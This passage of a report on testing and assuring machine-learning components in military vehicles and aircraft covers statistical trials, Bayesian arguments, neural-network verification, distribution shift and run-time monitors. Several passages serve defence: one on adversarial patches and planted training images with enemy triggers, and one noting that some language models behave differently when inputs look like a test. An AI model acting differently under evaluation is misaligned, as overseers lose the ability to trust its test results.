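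Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than real time. These may be testable even at very low failure rates. They calculate that if a system makes only one decision a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to meet the aircraft standard. They reject this approach for flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second, but a person detector in a supply vehicle is a better candidate. At a tenth of a second per image, a computer could process one image from each of 30,000 recorded encounters in less than an hour.

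Replay shifts the effort to recording and labelling the encounters. Butler and Finelli warned that checking each answer can take much longer than producing it. Replay is a good way to test the detector, but it tests the whole vehicle poorly because it cannot show what the camera would have seen next if the vehicle had braked.

Standards bodies have kept statistical testing despite these limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends it for validating systems at the most demanding safety level, while recognising that it can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability. Testing can still reveal that a system is much worse than claimed, which takes far fewer trials than demonstrating extreme reliability. For example, a detector that misses 1 person in 1,000 would almost certainly fail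 a test that allows no misses in 5,000 encounters.

### Using what is known before the test

Aircraft flight software goes into service without being tested for a million years. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that its developers combine a feasible amount of testing with a detailed understanding of the design, which gives them reasons to expect few or no faults. Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine the two. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then increases the probability of the rates that best predicted the test results.

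Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a prior that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone has grounds for that much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs that the evidence supports. It updates every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the worst result (*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, 2025).

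For the supply vehicle, suppose an assessor has confidence *q*, before any testing, that the detector misses no more than 1 person in 100,000. The army needs to know only that the rate is no more than 1 in 10,000. The worst prior puts all the favourable belief at exactly 1 in 100,000, and all the doubt just above 1 in 10,000, because a detector that breaks the limit by a hair is the hardest bad detector to catch. After *n* clean encounters, the assessor's confidence that the detector meets the limit is at least

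*q*(1 − 0.00001)^*n* / [*q*(1 − 0.00001)^*n* + (1 − *q*)(1 − 0.0001)^*n*]

Setting this to 95% gives the amount of testing required:

| Confidence before the test that the miss rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean encounters needed for 95% confidence that it is at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 80% | 17,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts with a prior belief of 50% still needs all 30,000 encounters from the earlier formula. One who starts at 90% needs less than a third of that testing, and one who starts at 95% needs none. The argument therefore shifts from the number of trials to the reasons for the prior belief.

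In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, people are 95% confident that conventional software contains no faults. After *n* hours of testing without a failure, they can expect another 10*n* failure-free hours, ten times as many as testing alone supports. Taking the worst case for the remaining 5%, the chance of those 10*n* hours passing without a failure is about 96%. But that chance was already at least 95% before any testing, because the software was 95% likely to be faultless. Nearly all of the confidence therefore comes from the initial belief that the software has no faults, so that belief needs to be well founded.

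That is a serious difficulty for learned components, because nobody can credibly claim that a person detector is faultless. Bloomfield and Rushby go further. They argue that high confidence in ordinary software is justified by understanding its design, and that such understanding is currently infeasible for machine learning. They prefer to place little trust in the learned component and surround it with simpler safeguards, an approach the report examines later.

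An assessor might use the supplier's record instead. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, and nothing else is known, the probability of success next time is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Ten good detectors from the same supplier would therefore give a prior of 11/12, or about 92%. This would justify using the third row of the table only if the new detector were similar to the old ones and each of the ten had been shown to miss no more than 1 person in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity for software. Demonstrating the miss rate would take about 300,000 encounters without a miss for each detector, which is a larger test than the one the assessor was trying to avoid.

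A miss during the test lowers the guaranteed confidence more here than in the earlier formula. The assessor's favourable belief covers every miss rate from zero to 1 in 100,000, so the worst prior can put all of that belief on zero, which a single miss rules out. The guaranteed confidence then falls to zero unless the assessor can also justify a minimum miss rate, which means arguing that the detector is not too good. Salako and Muhammad include practical lower limits of this kind in their model.

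Bloomfield and Rushby combine the method with staged release, which they call bootstrapping. Before the system enters service, the owner needs confidence only in its first year, when few copies are in use. A first year without failures then supports confidence in the second, and so on. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, objects that the earliest users face the greatest risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the estimated risk is higher for early users, but consider this ethical if that risk is already tolerable. They say later experience lowers the estimate within the ALARP region. The army would still owe its first users any further protection that was reasonably practicable.

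Recent work on conservative Bayesian inference has mostly examined how the method behaves when the inputs are incomplete. The 2025 paper on collections of inference problems shows that the method's answers approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference as the assessor specifies more of the prior, so each further belief that the evidence can support makes the answer less pessimistic. Other researchers have extended the method to products that change after a period of safe operation and to trials that are not fully independent.

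Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper deals with records that lack detail. In their example, a driverless car's safety monitor made 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers, but a fleet's records might show only that there were four failures. A missed danger can kill and a false alarm usually doesn't, so an assessor might try to treat the four cautiously. Salako and Muhammad find that the assessor can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. If the army acts early, it can easily address this by requiring the vehicle to log what kind of error occurred, with enough of the camera footage to check, because nobody can recover that detail years later.

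### Proving a property of a neural network

Testing covers only a sample of inputs, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every input in a set. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) that Dstl funded, explains that safety arguments traditionally rely on proving that a system behaves deterministically and is safe across everything it does. A network with frozen weights is usually deterministic, since the same image produces the same bounding boxes, but proving that it is safe across everything it does is much harder.

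Formal verification of a neural network requires the network, a region of inputs and a property that the outputs must have. A program then tries to prove that every input in the region gives an output with that property. It may find a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in the region whose output lacks the property. It may also run out of time without establishing whether the property holds.

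A toy network shows how such a program works. It has one input, *x*, between 0 and 1, and two units. The first unit outputs *x*. The second outputs *x* − 0.5 if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The final score is the first output minus the second, plus 0.1. The engineers want to prove that the score is always above 0.

The quick method finds the range of each unit separately. The first output is at least 0 and the second is at most 0.5, so the score is at least 0 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4. This negative bound leaves the property unproved, but it isn't a counterexample, because the first output reaches its minimum when *x* is 0 and the second reaches its maximum when *x* is 1. The program then splits the problem into two cases. When *x* is below 0.5, the second output is 0 and the score is *x* + 0.1, which is at least 0.1. When *x* is 0.5 or more, the score is *x* − (*x* − 0.5) + 0.1 = 0.6. The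 property holds in both cases, which proves it.

Each unit that can be on or off may double the number of cases a proof must check. A network with 300 such units has up to 2^300 cases, more than 10^90. Verification programs avoid checking most of them by showing that many units can't switch within the chosen region of inputs. This is easier in a small region, so engineers can sometimes prove a narrow property of a large network but not a broad property of a small one.

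The classic demonstration concerned ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers trained 45 small networks to replace a table of advice, reducing more than two gigabytes of data to about three megabytes. Each network had 300 units and used five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, to score five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of these networks, such as that one of them would always advise a strong right turn when another aircraft was near and approaching from the left. For another property, they found a counterexample that random tests could easily have missed. Some of the proofs took many hours.

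Verification tools have since become much faster and can handle larger networks. Researchers have compared them in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. The organisers' 2025 summary lists eight teams, with 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. The ACAS Xu networks are still included, but the 2022 competition had already added an image classifier with 138 million weights. The properties tested for that classifier ranged from changes to a single pixel to small changes to every pixel. Network size is therefore no longer an absolute barrier, but verification is still limited to properties that engineers can write down, which is a more lasting constraint.

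### Why nobody can prove "detect every person"

In ACAS Xu, "near and approaching from the left" translates into ranges for five numbers. The corresponding property for the supply vehicle is that the detector reports a person whenever an image contains one in the vehicle's path. The required output is easy to write down, but specifying the inputs requires a mathematical description of every such image.

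As the first section explained, nobody knows how to write such a description. It would itself be a perfect person detector, and the army would use it in place of the neural network. Where engineers can't break a requirement down into detailed rules, the Ministry of Defence instead requires them to demonstrate that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the requirement's intent. That demonstration again depends on sampling and judgement.

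Engineers could define the region with a simulator instead. They might specify every image that the simulator can produce by varying a soldier's height, distance and angle to the sun, and then try to prove that the detector finds the soldier in all of them. A successful proof would establish a real property of the detector, but only for simulated soldiers. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out decades ago, about conventional software, that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that the description can be wrong. For example, if the simulator has no sand-coloured smocks, the proof doesn't cover soldiers wearing them.

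### What a proof of local robustness covers

Most proofs about image networks therefore concern local robustness. The engineers take one image *x* in which the detector correctly finds a person, and choose a small number ε. They then try to prove that the detector still finds the person in every image *x*′ that satisfies

|*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 2. The region then contains an enormous number of images that all look the same to a human. A proof rules out the kind of failure described in the first section, in which faint changes across millions of pixels add up to a large change in the score. No amount of random testing could do that, because a random pattern of faint changes would almost never be a harmful one. An enemy, however, might deliberately search for a harmful pattern.

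However, the proof covers very little of what happens on a real track. If the soldier takes half a step sideways, the pixels along the edge of the body may change by 50 or 100 levels, well over the limit of 2. A change of uniform or a passing cloud has a similar effect. The vehicle's next photograph will therefore almost certainly be outside the proven region around any earlier one.

A proof of robustness shows that small changes to an image do not change a detector's output, but it does not show that the output is correct. If the detector misses a kneeling soldier in one image, engineers may be able to prove that it also misses the soldier in every slightly altered version of that image. The detector is robust in this case, but a vehicle relying on it would still run the soldier over.

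Engineers can get more from local proofs by treating each one as a stricter kind of trial. Suppose they draw 30,000 independent encounters at random from the operating conditions, take one image from each and prove that the detector finds the person robustly every time. By the earlier formula, they can be 95% confident that it would do so in at least 9,999 of every 10,000 such encounters. This result is stronger than 30,000 ordinary detections because it also covers faint interference with the images. But it still assumes that the trials are representative and independent, and the engineers still have to collect and label all 30,000 encounters.

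Proof is more useful for parts of the vehicle that work with only a few numbers. For example, engineers could try to prove that whenever the detector reports a person within the stopping distance, the control software orders full braking within a tenth of a second, at every speed the vehicle can reach. The proof would not show whether the detector's report is correct. It would also depend on a formula for the stopping distance. If that formula assumed dry gravel, the software could order braking within the proven time on wet clay and the vehicle could still hit someone.

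## Why can a test result fail to hold in the field?

If the test encounters don't resemble those in service, the result can be wrong by far more than its stated margin, and more tests of the same kind won't help. They can differ because the inputs change, because the army has too little real data, or because an enemy interferes. A result can also fail to hold because the test measured something other than the task.

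### When the inputs change

A US Air Force trial that became public in December 2021 illustrates how large the error can be. An experimental target-recognition program had performed well at finding a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with an oblique view. The program then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, put its accuracy on this task at "maybe about 25 percent", according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program still reported 90% confidence, so an analyst who trusted that figure would have expected 10 wrong answers in every 100 instead of about 75.

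The story, from Air & Space Forces Magazine's news round-up (2021), is based on one general's spoken account and gives no sample size. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the figures can't show which change caused the drop in performance. The high confidence is not very surprising, because a network computes its confidence score from the same weights as its answer. Training makes high scores go with right answers on the training images, but doesn't guarantee this on other images.

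Later research has measured such drops more carefully. Researchers usually score a detector by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds more objects, names them correctly, places its boxes accurately and raises fewer false alarms. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested a detector that finds cars in overhead images. It scored 56.2 on ordinary test images, but only 34.2 on the same images with computer-generated weather added.

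*Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025) reports that detectors trained on aerial images of one region do poorly in others, where the roads, vehicles and camera settings differ. Adding artificial images of the new region to the training data raised a detection score by 4% to 23% compared with training on the original region alone.

A detector can also get worse without meeting anything new, because its overall miss rate is an average:

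overall miss rate = Σ (share of encounters in each condition × miss rate in that condition)

Suppose the invented supply vehicle's detector misses 1 in 20,000 people in dark clothing and 1 in 200 in sand-coloured smocks, and 1% of people wear the smocks. The overall miss rate is 0.99/20,000 + 0.01/200, or about 1 in 10,000, the usual invented figure. The army then issues new sand-coloured smocks, and half the people the vehicle meets now wear them. The detector's weights have not changed, but the miss rate rises to 0.5/20,000 + 0.5/200, or about 1 in 400. The fleet would kill about 2.5 people a year instead of 0.1. Each of the 200 soldiers would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 80, more than ten times the Health and Safety Executive's limit for workers.

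A team that had recorded clothing in its tests could have predicted this with the reweighting described in the previous section, but only if some people in the tests had worn the smocks.

### Scarce data, synthetic images and simulation

A car company that finds such a gap can usually collect more images, but armies often can't. As Defense One explains, they may have plenty of overhead imagery but very little from other angles, and Chinese or Russian missiles are harder to photograph than pedestrians. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) adds that many military scenes involve rare events or restricted equipment, and that public sources offer little variety. The Ukrainian database described in the first section shows that a war can end the shortage, but its 6 million detections come from one war and may not represent another.

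Developers therefore render synthetic images from 3D models or produce them with generative AI. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review from Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes, finds that these images help. In one experiment, adding many simulated military vehicles to a small set of real photographs improved detection, and more variety among the simulated vehicles improved it further.

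Detectors trained on synthetic images often perform much worse on real ones. Synthetic images tend to have less varied fine texture, for example, and a detector can come to rely on features that exist only in them. Several studies have found that variety in the training images helps more than realism. Adding even a few real photographs to the training set can also help a lot, for reasons that researchers haven't settled. Hofmeijer and colleagues conclude that broader training data gives no assurance that a detector will perform well in service, because nobody can anticipate all the variation it will meet.

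Synthetic images are riskier in a test than in training. If poor training images produce a poor detector, a test on real photographs will reveal it. But poor test images can make a bad detector look good, and the team may have no other test to catch the error. Synthetic images are still useful for finding faults, because a tester can add fog to a scene and keep everything else the same. A failure in simulated fog is a good reason to test in real fog, but a pass may not hold there if the simulation is inaccurate.

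The same problem affects simulations of whole machines. Most published comparisons with reality come from civil robots, and their results disagree with each other. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) ranked nine robot-control models in simulation and again on real robots. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, was between 0.18 and 0.58. Performance dropped most in the real world on tasks that needed precise alignment or complicated contact.

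Other simulators have done much better. *WorldComposer* (2026) found a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success rates on three tasks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes one simulator with a correlation of 0.989 across eight models and another with 0.86, although the second underestimated how often the robots would succeed. Some simulators can therefore predict real performance well, but a buyer can't assume that a particular one will.

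A high correlation between simulated and real results isn't enough for an ALARP argument. Suppose a simulator gives three detectors miss rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 100,000, and their real rates are 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000. The correlation is 1, but every estimate of deaths is ten times too low. The army could safely use this simulator to choose between the detectors. If it used the simulator to decide whether to buy the £3 million second sensor, the sensor would appear to avert 0.09 deaths instead of 0.9. The ratio of cost to benefit would rise from 1.7 to about 17, and the army would wrongly reject the sensor.

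Testers can correct for this by running some trials both in simulation and for real. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes SureSim, a method that combines a few such pairs with many simulated runs to estimate real performance with a margin of error. The gain in precision depends on ρ, the correlation between simulated and real outcomes across the paired trials. In standard statistics, with unlimited simulated runs, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times the variance from the real trials alone. Each paired trial then adds as much precision as about five real trials alone if ρ is 0.9, but only 1.1 if ρ is 0.3. SureSim's results fit this pattern, with simulated runs adding no precision where the correlation was low.

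The correlation between real and simulated results, ρ, is hard to measure when failures are rare. At a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, a team that paired 5,000 real encounters with simulated ones would expect an average of 0.5 misses in the real set, which is too few to estimate ρ reliably.

### An enemy who hides, deceives or tampers

Tests usually estimate performance in conditions that arise by chance, but an enemy chooses the conditions. Suppose a mine-detection aid is tried on ten equally common types of mine. It finds every mine of nine types and half of the tenth, so it finds 95% overall. An enemy who learns this will lay only the tenth type, and the aid will find 50%.

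Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, measured how ordinary camouflage affects an object detector. They trained the detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged, and tested it on 303 real photographs, from public sources, of seven of those types in camouflage. Its mean average precision (mAP) was 86.6 without camouflage and 56.8 with it. Foliage and netting lowered the score most, while multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, lowered it less.

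Most of the photographs were close-ups in which the vehicle was still clearly visible, so the detector's main difficulty was telling one type from another. This weakness would hardly matter in a driverless lorry that only has to avoid a tank, but it would be serious in a targeting aid that has to distinguish a Russian T-90 from a German Leopard 2.

Synthetic data recovered part of the loss. When Stein and colleagues used an AI image editor to add artificial camouflage to some of the training photographs, the detector's score on real camouflage rose to 69.9, with no loss on uncamouflaged vehicles. Even plain black bars across the training images raised it to 62.6. But the editor drew multi-spectral camouflage badly, and the score on real multi-spectral camouflage fell from 75.4 to 70.9, though results varied a lot between training runs. That score rose to 76.5 after they tuned the editor on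 14 pairs of images based on real examples, and to 79.8 when they used more of the artificial images. The results suggest that a team needs to know what the enemy's camouflage looks like before it can prepare for it, but they come from one detector and a small test set.

Enemies can also use patterns designed to confuse a detector. Woo and Lee printed such patterns, placed them on or around three cars and filmed the cars from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. The detector's average confidence fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level. In earlier computer tests, patterns around the car had reduced confidence by 86% and patterns on the roof by 73%. Outdoors, the roof patterns generally worked better, so a defence team that had relied on the computer tests would have prepared for the less effective type.

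The study used only one detector, which was fairly old. Lower confidence doesn't always mean a missed car, because the detector still reports a car if the score stays above its threshold. Some of the effect may come from covering part of the car, since patches without an optimised pattern also made the detector perform worse in the computer tests.

By contrast, *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) reports that physical tests of printed decals on vehicles detected no effect, although simulations had predicted a success rate of about 12.1%. Given their margin of error, the tests could rule out only success rates above 13.3%, so the simulated figure might still be right.

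Tampering is harder to detect by testing. A detector trained on images planted by an enemy will behave normally until the enemy's chosen pattern appears. Ordinary test images won't contain that pattern, however many are used. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* warns that commercial AI models make such attacks easier, because military versions aren't properly separated from commercial ones and an attacker may reach the data or the weights through the supply chain.

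### When the test measures a stand-in

A test can match field conditions and still mislead if it scores something easier to measure than the task itself. In a US Air Force exercise called DASH-2, human staff and AI tools planned how to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. The staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, which relays a Breaking Defense report. The AI tools were 400 times as fast per plan, but some of their plans wouldn't have worked. If an officer needed five minutes to check each of the ten, checking them would take 50 minutes, about three times as long as the staff took to write theirs.

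Mean average precision (mAP), the usual score for detectors, has a similar weakness. The supply vehicle must detect a person in its path in time to brake, and how tightly the detector's box fits the person hardly matters. Because tighter boxes raise mAP, a new version of the detector could score higher while missing more people. The army should instead count the people the detector misses within the stopping distance.

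Testers can also treat a test of one component as a test of the whole system. During the 2003 Iraq war, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado aircraft for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* lists the causes found by a Royal Air Force inquiry, including the way Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing, the battery's autonomous operation and the lack of an identifying signal from the Tornado. Patriot was not a machine-learning system, but testing any classifier on its own would not cover most of these causes.

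The data a system receives in service can also be faulty. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a secondary account of LA Times reporting, links an American strike on a school to faults in the databases behind AI-aided targeting. If that is right, a model could pass every test on an accurate database and still help select a school as a target.

### Which failures would the British data rules catch?

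The Ministry of Defence covers machine-learning data in paragraphs 156 to 163 of its AI directive. The compulsory duties there are to produce separate training, test and verification data, to assure and record where data came from, and to keep data under version control. Most of the rules that would catch the failures above are only recommendations:

| Failure | Relevant data duty | Status | Would compliance catch it? |
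|---|---|---|---|
| A new sensor or angle, as in the Air Force trial | Use training data from sensors like those on the final system | Should | Very probably |
| Sand-coloured smocks become common | Reflect real-world distributions | Should | Only if someone updates the expected distribution |
| Enemy camouflage | Collect verification data separately, including cases on and beyond the edge of the ODD | Should, where possible | Only if the team can get images of the camouflage |
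| Misleading synthetic images | Validate synthetic data for how the AI uses it | Should | Probably, if there are real images to compare |
| Planted training images | Assure and record where data came from | Must | Sometimes, because an honest-looking source can contain planted images |
| A score that doesn't match the task | None | None | No |

Even when a team separates its data as required, testing can miss gaps in the data. The team may divide one collection into three parts, and the directive then recommends that each part have the same characteristics as the whole. This fairly tests whether the detector learned from the collection, but any gap in the collection appears in all three parts. Collecting the verification data separately would help, but the ministry asks for that only where possible.

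Other parts of the directive are firmer. Requirements must describe the operating context, including how the training and test data should be distributed, and verification must cover the whole ODD. The ministry also recommends that requirements include meaningful measures of acceptable performance, which might have exposed the problem with mAP. A team that did all this would catch most of the changes it could foresee. The rules offer much less protection against an enemy's surprises, because no one can collect images of them in advance.

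### General-purpose language models

The supply vehicle's detector has one job, and its ODD would fit on a page. A general-purpose language model might be used both to summarise maintenance reports and to draft an attack plan. Its users can type or paste in anything, so nobody can write a useful list of its operating conditions or work out how many of them a test has covered.

Developers often cite benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks meant to measure a model's general ability. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that these scores can't support claims about a particular military use, such as identifying targets. It points to aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against requirements for its kind of use and have no test for vehicles in general. The argument is convincing for safety claims, but a benchmark could still help a buyer eliminate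 weak models early, as long as nobody uses the score in the safety case as evidence about the task.

The obvious remedy is to narrow the model's use. Cropsey, an Air Force official, argues for this in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, saying that operators with a narrow task keep a good sense of what the results should look like. A narrow use also helps testers. If the army uses a model only to turn supply requests into a standard form, testers can draw a sample of real requests and mark each form right or wrong. But the army gives up most of the flexibility that made the model attractive, and it then has to stop people from using the model for other things.

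Two problems remain even after the use is narrowed. First, the buyer usually knows little about the training data, so it can't tell whether the test questions, or close copies of them, were included. If they were, a high score might partly reflect memorised answers. The buyer would also struggle to meet the ministry's requirement to record where data came from. Second, some models behave differently when their input looks like a test. A larger test of the same kind would repeat that error, so testers have to make their inputs hard to distinguish from everyday work.

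### Trials, red teams and systematic coverage

Operational trials address several of these causes at once because they test the complete system in realistic conditions with its real users. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* recommends data from actual conditions when the stakes are high, and repeated testing when a weapon moves to a new environment. It also favours fielding a few functions at a time. A National Academies study of Air Force testing says that a system's users have as much say as its developers in how much testing is enough. But a trial is held in a particular place, often in one season and without a real enemy, so a June trial on an English range can't show how a detector performs in snow.

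A red team plays the enemy and tries to make the system fail. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* criticises AI companies for red teaming that looks for harmful outputs without defining harm for a particular use. It suggests that ordinary stress testing at the edges of a system's requirements would be more useful.

That objection is easier to answer for a supply vehicle than for a general-purpose model. The army could ask a red team to try to make the vehicle hit a dummy on a marked track, in daylight and below the speed limit. A success would reveal a specific hazard, but not how often it occurs. If the red team failed, the army would know only that this team hadn't found a way in the time it had.

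Testers can also cover the ODD systematically. If they list three kinds of clothing, three light levels, three postures and three types of ground, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. A standard design covers every pair of conditions, such as kneeling at dusk or sand-coloured clothing on gravel, in just nine combinations. With 13 factors of three options each, there are about 1.6 million combinations, and 27 are enough to cover every pair.

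Testing each pair of conditions once takes relatively few runs and can find combinations in which the detector nearly always fails. It is poor at finding moderate weaknesses, because if the detector misses 1 time in 200, a single run has only a 1 in 200 chance of showing a miss. It may also overlook a failure that needs three conditions at once, and it doesn't test the effect of any factor that nobody listed.

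There is less evidence on whether any of these methods predicts performance in the field. The robot studies show that some simulators do for tasks that robots fail fairly often, but not for miss rates as low as 1 in 10,000. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite work in which simulated tests of object detectors reproduced many of the trends in real tests, but a real test isn't the same as military service. A proper check of a military system would compare its test result before service with its record in service, and the Ministry of Defence's published report on responsible AI contains no such figures.

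An army could make this comparison itself, perhaps within weeks. In the invented example, the fleet meets 1,000 people in about five weeks. If the miss rate is 1 in 10,000, as in the tests, the chance of at least one miss is about 10%. If the new smocks have raised the rate to 1 in 400, the chance is about 92%. A few weeks of records can therefore reveal a large error in the test result, although that is far too short a period to confirm a low miss rate. At the higher rate, there is also about a 22% chance of a death in those weeks, so the army should keep a safety driver on board while it collects the records.

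## How much risk do back-up systems, monitors and human operators remove?

A safety driver catches some of the detector's misses before they hurt anyone, but the detector still misses just as many people. An ALARP argument for a learned component usually relies on safeguards of this kind. The risk a safeguard removes depends on how well it works when the learned component fails, and a back-up that works 90% of the time in general may work much less often then.

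### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance lets engineers use a controller that they can't fully verify. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe how it splits the control system into a part that pursues the task and a part that only enforces safety. On the supply vehicle, it would repeat these steps many times a second:

1. The untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a speed and direction.
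2. A monitor reads the vehicle's position and speed from ordinary instruments, and works out whether the vehicle could still avoid danger after carrying out the proposal.
3. A switching rule lets the proposal through if the vehicle could, and blocks it otherwise.
4. When the rule blocks a proposal, a simple fallback takes over, such as full braking in a straight line. Engineers verify the fallback by conventional methods.

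The monitor has to act before anything goes wrong. In Hobbs and colleagues' example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The switching rule therefore depends on what the fallback can still achieve. If the vehicle travels at speed *v*, its brakes take a time *t* to respond and they then slow it at a rate *a*, it stops in a distance of

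*vt* + *v*²/2*a*

A vehicle travelling at 10 metres a second needs 12 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. The monitor must intervene at least that far from the end of the approved track. If wet clay halves the braking rate, the stopping distance rises to 22 metres. A monitor set for dry gravel would still intervene at 12 metres, and the vehicle would leave the approved track at about 7 metres a second.

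The main attraction of run-time assurance is that engineers can change the untrusted controller without verifying the monitor and fallback again. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the controller. If the fallback fails once in every 1,000 activations, a controller that needs it once a year will cause an accident about once in 1,000 years, while one that needs it every day will cause one about every three years.

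The fallback can be a recovery manoeuvre instead of a stop, and it can back up a human pilot as well as an AI. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness over Arizona in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

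### The X-62A flight tests

The US Air Force used a similar arrangement to let learned agents fly the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16 on which test pilots try out experimental flight controls. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), AI agents flew it against simulated opponents in 12 tests in December 2022. In September 2023 an agent flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

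Kohler counts 21 test flights in total, and DefenseScoop (2024) gives the same number for December 2022 to September 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* instead reports 21 flights before the dogfights began. 21 is probably the total, since that figure comes from the Air Force's own account.

A safety system from the 1990s monitored more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the jet approached a limit, a "safety trip" disengaged the AI, stabilised the aircraft and gave control to a safety pilot on board. The pilots could also disengage the AI. Bill Gray, the test school's chief test pilot, said every test was "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying. The team could therefore experiment freely, and it changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. AFRL says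 engineers updated agents and flew them again within hours.

Kohler reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the arrangement protected the crews, but weaker evidence about the agents, because Kohler gives no figure for automatic trips, which could have stopped an agent before a pilot needed to. Even if all 21 flights had been free of any intervention and were a fair sample of service flying, they would rule out, at 95% confidence, only an intervention rate above about 1 flight in 7.5.

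Outsiders also can't tell how well the agents fought, because officials withheld the results. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that Colonel James Valpiani, who ran the test school, acknowledged there was no pathway to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a related flight test, says it covers a subset of what an operational system would need, and its flight scenarios were all planned in advance.

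*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face contested environments and uncooperative adversaries. Later tests have addressed some of these limits. In April 2026 an AI agent used live infrared data to complete 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2026), announced in July that AI was also flying a modified standard F-16. That jet still carries a pilot who can switch the AI off, so the flights can't show how an agent would perform without one. They also can't show how it would perform against an enemy jamming its sensors.

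Run-time assurance can also intervene more gradually than a safety trip. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports X-62A flight tests of software that mixes the pilot's command with a safe manoeuvre, giving the manoeuvre more weight as the jet nears a limit. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the software kept the jet within limits on altitude, g-force and location, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The method doesn't depend on who or what gives the commands, but the tests used a human pilot, and a learned agent might approach a limit in a way that no test pilot had tried.

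### Why a missed person is harder to guard against

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish guards that engineers can verify conventionally from guards that themselves need machine learning to perceive their surroundings. Ordinary instruments can measure an aircraft's altitude, speed and g-force, but they can't detect whether a person is standing on a track. A conventional navigation system could keep the supply vehicle on its approved route. But if the monitor uses the detector's own list of people to decide when to brake, it will treat the track as clear when the detector misses someone.

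The laser scanner considered earlier, which stops the vehicle for any obstacle, avoids this problem. But simple guards can leave other hazards uncovered. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions.

They also suggest changing the task so that a simple guard is enough. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on its own isolated track does not need sophisticated perception. An army could fence off such a track inside a depot, but it would struggle to keep soldiers off one near its forward positions.

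### Monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs

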